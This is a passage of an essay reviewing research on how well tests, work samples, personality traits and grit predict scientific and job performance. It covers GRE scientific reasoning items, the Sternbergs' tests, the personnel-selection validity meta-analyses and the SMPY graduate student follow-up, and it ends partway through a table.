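Scorers sorted the answers into categories that four judges had already ranked by quality. The judges agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.92. Each candidate received several scores, including the average quality of her answers, the number of answers, and the number that were both unusual and good. An answer generally counted as unusual if it made up no more than 5% of all answers.

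In October 1973, 3,586 people taking the GRE psychology test each answered two or three of these items. Frederiksen and Ward combined the results to estimate how six-item tests lasting about 45 minutes would perform. The table shows the lower of their two estimates of reliability, along with correlations with the GRE verbal score.

| Test | Reliability: average quality | Reliability: number of ideas | Reliability: unusual good ideas | GRE verbal and average quality | GRE verbal and number of ideas |
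|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating Hypotheses | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Evaluating Proposals | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Solving Methodological Problems | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Measuring Constructs | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The count of unusual good ideas comes closest to what most people mean by creativity, but it was the least reliable score on every test. Such ideas are rare, so a candidate's score depends on one or two answers.

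Candidates who wrote more ideas did not write better ones on average. On three of the tests, the number of ideas had almost no correlation with their average quality, and on Solving Methodological Problems the correlation was −0.37. Candidates who had slightly more time per item wrote about 15% more ideas, but the average quality was the same.

Quality on one test was also a poor predictor of quality on some others. Average quality correlated at 0.63 between Evaluating Proposals and Solving Methodological Problems, but at only 0.06 between Formulating Hypotheses and Solving Methodological Problems. The number of ideas was more consistent across tests, with correlations of 0.30 or higher. These estimates are rough (one was 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation), but they give little support to a single ability to think scientifically.

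### The follow-up after one year

Frederiksen and Ward sent the candidates a questionnaire in April 1975, when most of them should have been finishing their first year of graduate school. Only 654 of those who replied were graduate students in psychology, and the main analysis used 251 of them, about 60 for each test.

The quality scores did not predict the questionnaire answers. Of the 462 correlations between them, 21 were statistically significant, and about 23 would be expected by chance. The three scores based on counting ideas did slightly better. Averaged over the four tests, they had correlations of 0.15 to 0.19 with having taken part in collaborative research. Two of the three also correlated with publishing, at 0.18 and 0.13. By comparison, the GRE verbal and quantitative scores correlated with publishing at 0.04 and zero, and the GRE psychology test at 0.16.

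This is weak evidence that the tests predict research ability, because the students reported their own activities and did so after only one year. Students with more ideas also tended to be in more highly rated departments, which may have given them more chances to join a project.

But the quality scores were unlikely to show a correlation, because each student had answered only three items. A six-item test with a reliability of 0.62 has a reliability of about 0.45 when cut to three items. If the quality of someone's hypotheses truly correlated at 0.2 with research activity, the observed correlation would have been about 0.13, which is barely detectable with 250 students.

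Cost was another obstacle, because people had to read every answer. *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions of a Test* (Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward, 1978) compared a version with written answers to one that a machine could score. *A New Look at Formulating Hypotheses Items* (Carlson and Ward, 1988) still treated the cost of scoring as one of two major issues to settle before the items could go into regular use.

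### The Sternbergs' tests

The psychologists Robert and Karin Sternberg took up a similar idea, apparently independently of this earlier work. In *Measuring Scientific Reasoning for Graduate Admissions in Psychology and Related Disciplines* (2017), they argue that tests like the GRE measure a narrow range of analytical skills. They wrote three short tests and gave them to two groups of Cornell undergraduates, one of 124 students and one of 149.

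In an item on generating hypotheses, a girl cries whenever her nanny collects her from nursery school, and an observer concludes that the two get on badly. The student lists other explanations. In an item on generating experiments, the student designs a study to test whether coffee improves exam results. An item on drawing conclusions describes 200 students whose mathematics improved after they took a new course, and asks whether this shows that the course works. (It doesn't, because there was no comparison group, and the students might have improved anyway.)

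Raters counted the valid hypotheses in one test and, in the other two, judged how well answers followed the principles of experimental design, such as including a control group. In *The Relation of Tests of Scientific Reasoning to Each Other*, Sternberg, Wong and Sternberg (2019) later added items from the natural sciences and gave the tests to another 88 students. The table shows how closely two raters agreed in the 2017 studies and how consistently students performed across items in 2019.

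| Skill | Agreement between raters, first group | Agreement between raters, second group | Consistency across items, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Generating experiments | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Agreement on hypotheses was very high because the raters only had to count them. A test can be unreliable even when raters agree perfectly, because a student may do much better or worse on one item than on the next.

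The three skills were related, but not closely. Their correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.43 in the first group, from 0.30 to 0.36 in the second, and from 0.33 to 0.50 for the new items in 2019. Students who thought of many hypotheses about psychology also tended to think of many about the natural sciences (r = 0.70), so this skill does not seem to be tied to one subject.

The correlations with the SAT are harder to interpret. In the first group, students with higher SAT mathematics scores did slightly worse on hypotheses and conclusions (−0.24 for both). In the second group, all the correlations were positive, with a maximum of 0.25. The text of the 2019 article reports negative correlations, but those figures are identical to the first group's from 2017, and the article's table for the new students shows mostly weak positive correlations.

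The negative correlations in the first group may be due to collider bias, since Cornell students with lower SAT scores probably had other strengths that helped them get in.

Sternberg and colleagues also tried multiple-choice versions with 139 students. These are much easier to score but correlated at only 0.28 with the written versions. The multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.33 with SAT reading, compared with 0.12 for the written scores. Choosing the best of five hypotheses is a different task from thinking of one, and probably depends more on careful reading.

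### Divergent thinking and remote associates

Creativity tests usually have no scientific content. Divergent thinking means producing many different answers to an open question, such as what one could do with an empty tin can. The psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished it from convergent thinking, the search for a single correct answer. Scorers of divergent thinking tests typically count the answers and judge how varied, rare and detailed they are.

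The Remote Associates Test, published by Sarnoff and Martha Mednick in the 1960s, requires convergent thinking. Test-takers see three words and must find a fourth that links them. For "lines", "white" and "blank", the answer could be "paper". The test is based on the theory that creative people connect ideas that others keep apart. It is easy to score, but a large vocabulary probably raises scores.

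In a 2008 meta-analysis, Kyung Hee Kim found that divergent thinking scores had an average correlation of about 0.22 with creative achievement, compared with about 0.17 for IQ.

More recent work broadly agrees. A meta-analysis of 117 correlations from 30 studies found an average correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement. The correlation was stronger for achievement in science than in the arts, so the average may understate how much intelligence matters for research. An Arabic-language meta-analysis by El-Banna, Metwaly and Abdel-Latif found that divergent thinking predicted creative achievement but convergent thinking had no statistically significant effect. This counts somewhat against tests of convergent thinking like the Remote Associates Test.

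Divergent thinking tests measure something that intelligence tests mostly miss. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, a meta-analysis of 112 studies, reports a correlation of only 0.25 between the two. If all these figures held for the same people, adding a divergent thinking test to an intelligence test would raise the correlation with creative achievement from 0.16 to about 0.25.

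### What the tests were checked against

None of these figures is a correlation with scientific discovery. "Creative achievement" in this literature often means self-reported accomplishments. The widely used Creative Achievement Questionnaire, for example, covers accomplishments in fields from dance and humour to scientific research. Yörük and Sen (2022) examined its reliability in *A Reliability Generalization Meta-Analysis of the Creative Achievement Questionnaire*.

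Many of the people studied are also very young. *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*, by Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, updated the evidence on divergent thinking by pooling studies. One of these tested 61 second-grade pupils and measured their achievements at the same time, using a checklist of creative activities. Another followed 46 gifted school pupils for seven years, which is better but still too short to show who makes discoveries.

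The Sternbergs had no data on later research, as they acknowledge. They relied instead on convergent validity (tests of the same ability should correlate with each other) and discriminant validity (those tests should correlate less with tests of different abilities). Their tests roughly met both conditions. But a test unrelated to research ability, such as naming dog breeds, would probably also correlate weakly with the SAT. A low correlation with existing tests means a new test could improve predictions, but only data on later research can show whether it does.

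Sternberg and Sternberg reply that such data are hard to get. Undergraduates who take the tests go on to different graduate schools or to none, and range restriction would weaken a study of students already in graduate school. Discoveries may also take decades. Defenders of these tests can add that the GRE has been studied far more and still predicts research performance poorly.

The difficulty doesn't excuse the lack of any follow-up. Sternberg and Sternberg themselves cite Belgian research in which a test of judgment in realistic situations helped predict medical students' later performance in internships and practice. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed its participants for more than 25 years. In 1978, Frederiksen and Ward called for a follow-up based on whole careers, and the people they tested in 1973 have since had time to finish theirs. The GRE is a weak predictor,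 so a new test wouldn't need to be very good to improve on it. A validity of 0.2 for research output would match the best GRE result, and a study of about 200 students could detect it if their scores were well spread out.

### Finding a problem worth solving

These psychologists were most reliable at scoring the parts of research they could count. Raters agreed almost perfectly on the number of valid hypotheses but less well on whether a student had drawn the right conclusion. Frederiksen and Ward's scores for ideas that were both unusual and good were too unreliable to support strong conclusions about one person. This is a problem because a scientist usually needs one good explanation more than ten ordinary ones.

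None of the tests measured whether someone can find a problem worth solving. The 1949 study that Frederiksen and Ward drew on listed formulating problems and hypotheses among the basic tasks of research. But in both their tests and the Sternbergs', someone else has already chosen the finding to explain, the proposal to criticise or the hypothesis to test. Sternberg and Sternberg acknowledge that "taste in problems" is arguably even more important than the skills they tested.

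Taste in research problems is hard to test because there is no answer key. Experts could rate research questions that candidates propose, but reviewers at NeurIPS often disagreed about finished papers, and they would probably disagree more about questions that nobody had yet tried to answer.

In 2019, Sternberg and colleagues were working on a test of whether students can tell high-impact studies from low-impact ones. Such a test could have an answer key, because the studies' citation counts are known. But it would measure only whether students recognise good problems that other people have found. A student who had never thought of a new question might also do well by knowing which topics attract citations.

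## Work samples compared with general ability tests

In the scientific reasoning tests of Frederiksen and Ward and of the Sternbergs, students did small pieces of research. Employers have long tested applicants in a similar way, for example by giving a typist a letter to type. Psychologists have compared such tests with tests of general mental ability in several hundred studies of ordinary jobs. These jobs are very different from research, but the studies provide far more evidence than exists on tests for scientists.

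### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell distinguished between signs and samples. A sign indicates an underlying trait that ought to matter for the job, such as a score on a reasoning test. A sample is behaviour like the job itself. The clearest case is a work sample test, in which the candidate does part of the job under standard conditions. Using a sign requires a theory of which traits the job needs, while using a sample requires only a good description of the job.

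Many predictors fall between work samples and general ability tests. A job knowledge test covers what a worker has to know, but the candidate doesn't do any of the work. Similarly, a GRE subject test in chemistry is closer to a sample of a chemist's work than the GRE general test is. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. If the questions are about how candidates handled past problems at work, the answers are second-hand samples of their behaviour.

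Scores on work samples and general ability tests are also correlated, because able people tend to do well on both. In a review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, the correlation was 0.38.

### The estimates of 1998 and 2022

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review compared 19 predictors of job performance and had been cited more than 6,500 times by 2023. It gave only corrected validities, which estimate how well each method would predict performance among applicants if performance ratings contained no random error. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the figures and got much lower values for most methods.

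The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the range that should contain the true validity in 80% of settings, calculated from the standard deviations that Sackett and colleagues report. Biodata here means a questionnaire about a person's background, scored by how well each answer predicted performance in earlier groups.

| Predictor | Average before corrections | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Range for 80% of settings |
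|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Biodata | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work samples | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General mental ability | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

Both reviews found work samples only slightly more valid than ability tests, by 0.03 in 1998 and 0.02 in 2022. These differences are tiny compared with the variation in validity between settings. A better argument for work samples is that their validity varies less, so an employer is less likely to end up with a nearly useless test.

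The fall in overall validity matters more. In Taylor and Russell's example of an employer who hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants, a fall in validity from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the share of hires who succeed from 84% to 71%.

### Why the estimates fell

The 1998 figure for ability came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service used for decades. In jobs of medium complexity, scores correlated at 0.28 with supervisors' ratings. Hunter assumed that the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.36. He then corrected for range restriction, which raised it to 0.51.

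As with the GRE, this second correction requires knowing the spread of scores among applicants. Researchers have this in the usual predictive study, where an employer tests applicants, hires some of them and rates them later. They don't have it in a concurrent study, because they test only people who already have the job.

About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent. Meta-analysts typically took the average range restriction from the few predictive studies that reported it and applied it to every study. Sackett and colleagues argue that this corrects most studies far too much.

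Their reasoning follows from how the employees in a concurrent study got their jobs. The employer chose them by some other method, such as an interview, so their test scores have a narrower spread only to the extent that the test correlates with that method. Let ρ be this correlation among applicants, and suppose that hiring shrinks the spread on the other method to a fraction u of its original size. Only a share ρ² of the variance in test scores goes with the other method, and only that share shrinks. The remaining spread of test scores is therefore

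√(1 − ρ²(1 − u²))

If an employer hires the top half of applicants by their test scores, the spread of scores falls to 0.60 of its original size, and correcting for range restriction can raise a small correlation by about 67%. If the employer instead chooses the top half by an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the spread falls only to 0.92, and the correction raises the correlation by about 9%. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.5 between different kinds of selection method, and most were lower.

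A European meta-analysis by Salgado and colleagues shows how much the practice can matter. Its average correlation for ability tests was 0.29, which rose to 0.40 after correction for error in the ratings and then to 0.62 after correction for range restriction. But 78% of its studies were of current employees, and some of its estimates of restriction were based on the proportion of applicants hired, assuming that employers had selected on the test alone. That assumption can overstate restriction, as data from 174 American colleges show. The colleges offered places to an average of 62% of applicants. If they had chosen by SAT scores alone, applicants' scores would have been spread 1.54 times as widely as enrolled students' scores, but the actual ratio was 1.2.

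Hunter had no applicant data, so he pooled the employees in all the jobs and used the spread of their GATB scores as the spread of applicants for each job. It was 50% wider than the typical spread within a job. Hiring could have caused such a large difference only if employers took roughly the top 5% of applicants on a measure that correlated at 0.8 with the GATB. Sackett and colleagues thought this implausible and dropped the correction. They also included jobs of every complexity, a later set of 264 GATB studies and two European meta-analyses, which brought the estimate to 0.31.

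The estimate for work samples fell more than any other in the table because Sackett and colleagues changed its source. The earlier figure of 0.54 came from a 1974 review that predated meta-analysis. They replaced it with a 2005 meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues, which covered 54 studies and 10,469 people and found an average of 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for error in the measures of performance. All but one of the studies were concurrent, and Roth and colleagues did not correct for range restriction, so overcorrection does not explain the fall.

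Newer data also changed the estimate for job knowledge tests, which had come from a report on petroleum industry jobs. The new data support the idea behind work samples, that a test predicts performance better when its content matches the job. Knowledge tests designed for the specific job had an average uncorrected correlation of 0.31 with performance. The average was 0.22 when the analysis also included tests of irrelevant knowledge, such as mechanical aptitude tests for stenographers.

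### Ability tests in this century

Most of the evidence on ability is old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled only studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average correlation with job performance was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. The corrected correlation had a standard deviation of 0.11 across settings, so in most settings it would fall between about 0.08 and 0.36.

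*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier version of this analysis. Manufacturing jobs dominated the older data, and supervisors there mostly judged how much people produced and how well. Supervisors now also judge teamwork and helpfulness, which probably depend less on reasoning. If that explanation is right, ability may predict the technical part of a job as well as it ever did.

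At 0.22, general ability tests would have a much lower validity than work samples, at 0.33. But the figure for ability comes from recent studies, and the one for work samples comes from a 2005 meta-analysis. Ratings that give more weight to teamwork might have lowered the validity of work samples too.

How much an ability test adds to other methods also depends on which validity estimates one uses. Sackett and colleagues combined six predictors, including ability, structured interviews and biodata. Leaving out ability cut the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. By the same kind of calculation, adding an ability test to a work sample would raise the validity from 0.33 to 0.39 if the ability test's own validity is 0.31, and to about 0.35 if it is 0.22.

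### The case against the new estimates

Both sides accept the formulas for range restriction, but they disagree about how much scores varied among the employees in the old studies. Few of those studies recorded this variation.

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) showed that hiring can greatly narrow the spread in concurrent studies too, if employers hire a small share of applicants by a method that correlates strongly with the test. Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that such conditions are possible but uncommon, and that they favour correcting any study that has the necessary information. In their calculations, restriction becomes serious when the correlation is above 0.7 and the employer hires no more than a tenth of applicants.

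Critics can answer that employers often re-evaluate tests they already use, so the "current employees" in such a study may have been hired partly on their test scores. Promotions, dismissals and resignations can narrow the spread of scores further. These objections are reasonable, and algebra can't settle them because they depend on what employers did.

The psychologists Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran made the broader objection that ability tests have similar uncorrected validities in predictive and concurrent studies, which suggests similar range restriction in both. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett and colleagues answered that much of this evidence came from GATB studies, where employers hadn't used the scores to hire anyone in either design. They cited a 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues in which ability tests had an average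 validity of 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 in predictive studies that did not use the test for hiring, and 0.26 in those that did. One would expect this pattern if using a test to hire people narrows the range of their scores.

Ones and Viswesvaran also defended Hunter's correction. In reply, Sackett and colleagues applied his method to the later GATB studies, with an adjustment because applicants for a single job vary about 10% less than the whole workforce. They estimated that the spread among applicants was only 6% wider than among employees. They also cited Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis of the older studies, which found less restriction than Hunter had. With the same 10% adjustment, it implies that employees had 86% of the applicants' spread.

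That last figure is much less restriction than Hunter assumed, but Sackett and colleagues made no correction at all. Correcting the older GATB studies for it raises their average validity from 0.32 to about 0.37. Correcting the later studies for their 6% as well would raise the overall estimate from 0.31 to about 0.33, still far below 0.51.

Another objection was that data from this century might make ability tests look weaker than they are. By 2000 their value seemed well established, so researchers may have mainly published studies designed to show that some new test improved prediction beyond them. Sackett and colleagues compared studies that found such an improvement, studies that looked for one and didn't find it, and studies that didn't look. They reported no difference in the validity of ability tests across the three groups, though they described this check as preliminary.

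Correcting for range restriction can't easily restore the old figure for recent jobs. If every recent study had as much restriction as Hunter assumed, the usual formula would raise the corrected validity from 0.22 to only about 0.32. Even that overcorrects, because the analysis had already corrected its predictive studies for range restriction.

A more damaging criticism is about the ranking of methods. When data were missing, Sackett and colleagues made no correction rather than a doubtful one, a policy they call conservative estimation. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that if range restriction has lowered some validities more than others, differences between uncorrected figures may not be real differences between methods. This is a strong objection to using a gap of 0.02 to rank work samples above ability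 tests. It matters less for the gap between structured and unstructured interviews, which is 0.23.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, complained that the new estimates depended on too many subjective decisions. Several of the critics, including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, have since written a joint defence of ability tests in hiring and admissions (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025, *In defence of cognitive ability testing*). In *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection*, Le, Oh and colleagues (2025) propose a way around a key limitation in applying Case V, which they count among the most accurate corrections for indirect range restriction. Schmidt, who died in 2021, is a co-author. Better formulas will help, but they can't supply the missing information about how employers in the 1960s chose their staff.

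The evidence therefore suggests that the validity of ability tests is closer to 0.3 than to 0.5 in the older studies, and lower in recent ones. It remains unclear whether work samples predict better than ability tests.

### From ordinary jobs to research

These figures are mostly correlations with supervisors' ratings, which are a poor measure of what a scientist discovers. GRE quantitative scores, for example, correlated about three times as strongly with faculty ratings as with research output. If work samples show a similar gap, their validity for predicting discoveries could be well below 0.33.

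Ratings are also noisier in complex jobs. One meta-analysis found that two supervisors' ratings had an average reliability of 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones. *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do* discusses a claim by Foster and colleagues that common selection tests appear to predict performance much better once one removes the part of a rating that reflects the rater rather than the employee. The gain grows with the share of the variance in ratings that one treats as noise. If only a quarter of the variance reflects the employee, the correction doubles every correlation between test scores and ratings, but the corrected ratings still don't measure discovery.

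Few of the people in these studies were scientists, and research may depend more on reasoning than most jobs do. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of ability tests at 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for unskilled ones. Both figures include the disputed correction and are probably too high, but ability may still matter more in complex work. However, range restriction is probably more severe among scientists.

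Work samples only suit people who already know how to do the job. Sackett and colleagues point out that an employer who plans to train recruits can't sensibly use one. A laboratory could ask a postdoctoral applicant to analyse a difficult dataset, but giving a new graduate the same task would mostly show whether she had been taught the method. She might learn it in a month and overtake someone who arrived knowing it. Ability tests are more useful at that stage because they predict learning particularly well.

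### Job talks and trial projects

Universities already use something like work samples when they hire researchers. Candidates for a faculty post usually give a job talk, presenting their research to the department and answering questions. The talk is a good sample of how well they explain and defend results, but a weaker sample of how well they produce them, because the work may have taken years, and a supervisor may have chosen the problem and rescued the project when it went wrong. The private conversations during the rest of the visit are often unstructured interviews, the weakest method in the table. Asking every candidate the same questions and scoring the answers separately would take little extra effort.

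A trial project is more like the job itself. The candidate works in the laboratory for a few weeks or months, and its members see how she designs experiments and deals with mistakes. Many American biomedical programmes similarly have new doctoral students spend time in several laboratories before choosing one.

The nearest figure in the hiring literature is the validity of job tryouts, where an employer hires someone for a trial period. Schmidt and Hunter put it at 0.44, which would place tryouts above every method in Sackett and colleagues' new ranking. But the number comes from a 1972 report on the petroleum industry, and Sackett and colleagues left it out because they had only the average and no details of how the studies were done. It is therefore very weak evidence about trial projects in science.

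Luck is one problem with a short trial. An experiment can fail because of a bad batch of reagents, and a mediocre student can happen to get a project that works. Suppose the results of two short projects by the same person correlate at only 0.2. The result of one project would then correlate at no more than 0.45 with the person's long-run performance on such projects, while the average of four would correlate at up to 0.71. Judges can reduce the effect of luck by assessing how the candidate worked as well as what she found.

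A short trial also leaves out important parts of research. To make it fair and feasible, the supervisor usually sets a problem that the candidate can finish in the time available, so she doesn't have to find a question worth asking or decide after six months whether to abandon one. She also knows that people are watching, and most people can work hard for a few weeks, so her effort during the trial reveals little about how she will work in the third year of a project that isn't going well.

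A work sample that measures only how well someone carries out research could miss much of what determines success. If success depended equally on choosing problems, carrying out the work and persisting with it, and these three were uncorrelated, a perfect measure of carrying out the work would correlate with success at only 0.58. If the three correlated with one another at 0.3, the correlation with success would be 0.73.

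A longer trial would show more of a candidate's research ability, but few candidates can spend a year on one. Research master's programmes already include long projects, such as the nine-month internships in the Dutch study by Kurysheva and colleagues. Following those students through their doctorates would show how well the internships themselves predict later research performance.

Departments could also change the task by asking candidates to propose three problems, explain which one they would drop first, and spend the trial on the one they think best. Persistence is harder to sample directly, but interviewers can at least use a structured interview to ask each candidate about the problem she has worked on longest, what went wrong, and why she continued or stopped. They can then check her account with her former supervisor.

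## Conscientiousness, persistence and motivation

A research project can take years, much of it spent on work that fails. Two students with identical test scores may end up with very different research records if one keeps going and the other stops. An afternoon-long test can't measure this persistence, so psychologists have studied it through personality questionnaires and how people spend their time.

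Most studies of scientists' personalities use the five broad traits known as the Big Five: conscientiousness, openness to experience, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Conscientious people are hard-working, dependable and orderly. Open people are curious about new ideas and comfortable with unconventional ones. Grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues introduced in 2007, is perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Intrinsic motivation is the desire to do something because it is interesting, rather than for money or praise.

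A person can have one of these traits without the others. Suppose a doctoral student has to repeat a tedious calibration. If she is conscientious, she will do it properly because it is her job. If she has only intrinsic motivation, she may put it off and spend the weekend on a puzzle she enjoys. Openness might lead her to wonder whether an odd reading means something, and grit would keep her working on the same question five years later.

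### Scientists compared with other people

In a meta-analysis of personality and creativity, the psychologist Gregory Feist (1998) compared scientists with non-scientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with non-artists. He argued that one must first establish whether scientists differ in personality from everyone else. For choosing among applicants, the relevant comparison is between more and less creative scientists.

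Scientists scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-scientists on conscientiousness and impulse control, though this estimate came from only five comparisons. They also scored higher on scales for low openness (by 0.30 standard deviations) and introversion (0.26). But more creative scientists were more extraverted (by 0.39 standard deviations) and more open (0.31) than less creative ones, according to Matuschak's summary in *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*.

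The traits typical of scientists differ from those that go with creativity among them. Extraversion scales usually cover confidence and assertiveness as well as sociability, and a scientist who prefers to work alone may still need confidence to defend an unpopular result. Conscientiousness may matter less among scientists because careless people rarely finish a doctorate, which leaves little variation in the trait among scientists. It may also help less with unconventional success than with conventional success, for which Zell (2021) reports corrected correlations of 0.28 with academic performance and 0.20 with job performance.

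These differences, usually written as d, are small. With d = 0.31, a randomly chosen creative scientist would be more open than a randomly chosen less creative one about 59% of the time. If the two groups were the same size, the correlation between openness and being in the creative group would be about 0.15.

### Personality and publication records

Grosul's *In Search of the Creative Scientific Personality* surveyed 145 American scientists and scored their creativity by adding up standardised counts of papers and citations, the h-index and a further creativity index. Openness and neuroticism correlated positively with the total. Psychoticism, a trait in Eysenck's theory that combines coldness, impulsiveness and nonconformity, correlated negatively. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker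 ones. The total also gives a lot of weight to how much a scientist publishes.

Around 1980, Robert Helmreich, Janet Spence and their colleagues compared scientists' citations with their scores on a questionnaire about achievement motivation. Those who liked hard work and difficult tasks tended to have more citations. Those who most wanted to beat other people tended to have fewer, possibly because people who mainly want to win choose safe, fashionable problems. In 1984, Thomas Busse and Richard Mansfield reported that commitment to work was the trait most closely related to how much biologists, chemists and physicists published. But both teams studied people who already had careers, so a scientist's record could also have shaped her answers.

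Results in this literature depend heavily on the choice of outcome measure. *Relationships of personality to differential conceptions of creativity*, a review of 96 studies, found that personality explained up to eight times as much variance in some kinds of creativity measure as in others. Personality was more closely related to self-reported creativity and to measures of production than to other people's ratings. Confident people probably describe both their character and their achievements generously, which would create a correlation between the two self-reports even if confidence did not improve their work.

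Roberts, Feist and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence again in *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer* and found that creative scientists were high in openness, dominance, ambition and intelligence, and low in agreeableness. Most of these scientists worked in the twentieth century. Disagreeable people may have done better when scientists could work largely alone than they do now in large teams, so the older findings need testing on current scientists.

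### Grit and conscientiousness

Grit has had far more publicity than the other traits, partly because of a study of cadets at West Point, the American military academy. One paper reported that cadets with above-average grit were 99% more likely to complete basic training than those with average grit. The psychologist Marcus Credé told Iowa State University (2016) that the real figure was about 3%. The two numbers are compatible if 99% is the increase in the odds. If 95% of average cadets finish, for example, their odds of finishing are 19 to 1. Nearly doubling those odds gives 38 to 1, which means 97.4% of the grittier cadets finish.

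In *Much ado about grit* (2016), Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms pooled 584 results from 88 samples, covering 66,807 people, and found that grit was only moderately related to performance but very strongly related to conscientiousness. *New wine in an old bottle?* (Schmidt, Lechner and Danner, 2020) reports the corrected correlation between the two traits as 0.84. Credé points out that many questions on the grit scale are nearly word for word the same as conscientiousness questions.

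Grit overlaps so much with conscientiousness that measuring both improves a forecast very little. Hagen (2020) gives an average correlation of 0.15 between grit and academic performance, and correlations of 0.19 to 0.22 between conscientiousness and grades. If conscientiousness has a validity of 0.20, grit has a validity of 0.15, and the two correlate at 0.84, adding grit raises the validity of the forecast from 0.20 to only 0.203.

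Grit has two parts, perseverance of effort and consistency of interests. Credé and colleagues found that perseverance predicted academic performance even among equally conscientious people, while consistency was a weaker predictor. But conscientiousness scales also cover tidiness and punctuality, so a scale limited to hard work could predict grades better without measuring anything new. When Schmidt and colleagues tested this idea with 1,244 people, they found that perseverance was almost indistinguishable from productiveness, the part of conscientiousness that covers work ethic and persistence. Consistency of interests was more distinct, but it isn't obviously an advantage in research, since a scientist may do better by abandoning a question that has stopped yielding results.

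Evidence linking grit to careers is more limited than evidence linking it to grades. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* found that grit was associated with career success among German workers, but called the earlier evidence tenuous because it came mostly from small, selective samples such as novice teachers and salespeople. None of these results shows whether grit predicts discoveries.

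### The graduate students of 1992

The best evidence on personality comes from *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019), which followed up 714 doctoral students 25 years after the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth surveyed them in 1992. The students were in the first or second year of their doctorates, mostly in engineering and the physical sciences, at American universities ranked in the top 15 in their fields. The researchers invited every woman in each programme and an equal number of randomly chosen men, which gave them 346 women and 368 men with an average age of 24.5.

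The students supplied their GRE scores and completed questionnaires on interests, values, personality, work preferences and how they spent their week. In 2016 and 2017, McCabe and colleagues searched public records to find out which of them had become "STEM leaders". A participant qualified by meeting any one of six criteria:

- tenure at a research-intensive university
- a senior executive post at a Fortune 500 company
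- a senior government position
- at least 20 patents
- at least 75 publications
- at least $2.75 million in grants from the two main federal science funders

They also admitted eight people with comparable achievements, including an astronaut. In all, 152 participants qualified, or 26% of the men and 16% of the women. Just over half of the leaders had tenure at a research-intensive university, and 41% had at least 75 publications. This is a broad measure of career success, and someone could qualify without making an important discovery.

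GRE scores did not differ significantly between leaders and the others. Male leaders averaged 757 on the quantitative section and the other men averaged 746, a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, while the two groups of women had nearly equal averages. But about 30% of the men had the maximum score of 800, so the test couldn't rank the most able men. McCabe and colleagues call the test inappropriate for this group. They also had no test of spatial ability, which other studies have linked to achievement in science and engineering.

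All four groups were strongly interested in science. Male leaders scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than other men on investigative interests (enjoying science, mathematics and independent work) and 0.27 higher on theoretical values (caring about discovering truth). Female leaders did not differ significantly from other women on either measure.

In both sexes, leaders described themselves as more dominant and self-confident, and less inclined to seek sympathy. The personality differences were small to medium. McCabe and colleagues translated them into the Big Five and found that leaders were more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic. This contradicts Grosul's result for neuroticism and the older view that creative scientists are disagreeable. The studies' different criteria for success may explain the conflict, since running a department or a company requires getting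 on with people in a way that writing a highly cited paper may not.

As students, the men who became leaders cared more than other men about success at work and having challenging, independent jobs, and less about leisure, short hours and free weekends. The women who became leaders differed from other women mainly in wanting more independence. The table shows how these groups spent their time in graduate school and in their mid-thirties, when 75% of the participants took part in a follow-up.

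| Measure | Male leaders | Other men | d | Female leaders | Other women | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly leisure hours in graduate school | 15.3 | 19.2 | −0.35 | 14.7 | 16.1 | −0.14 |
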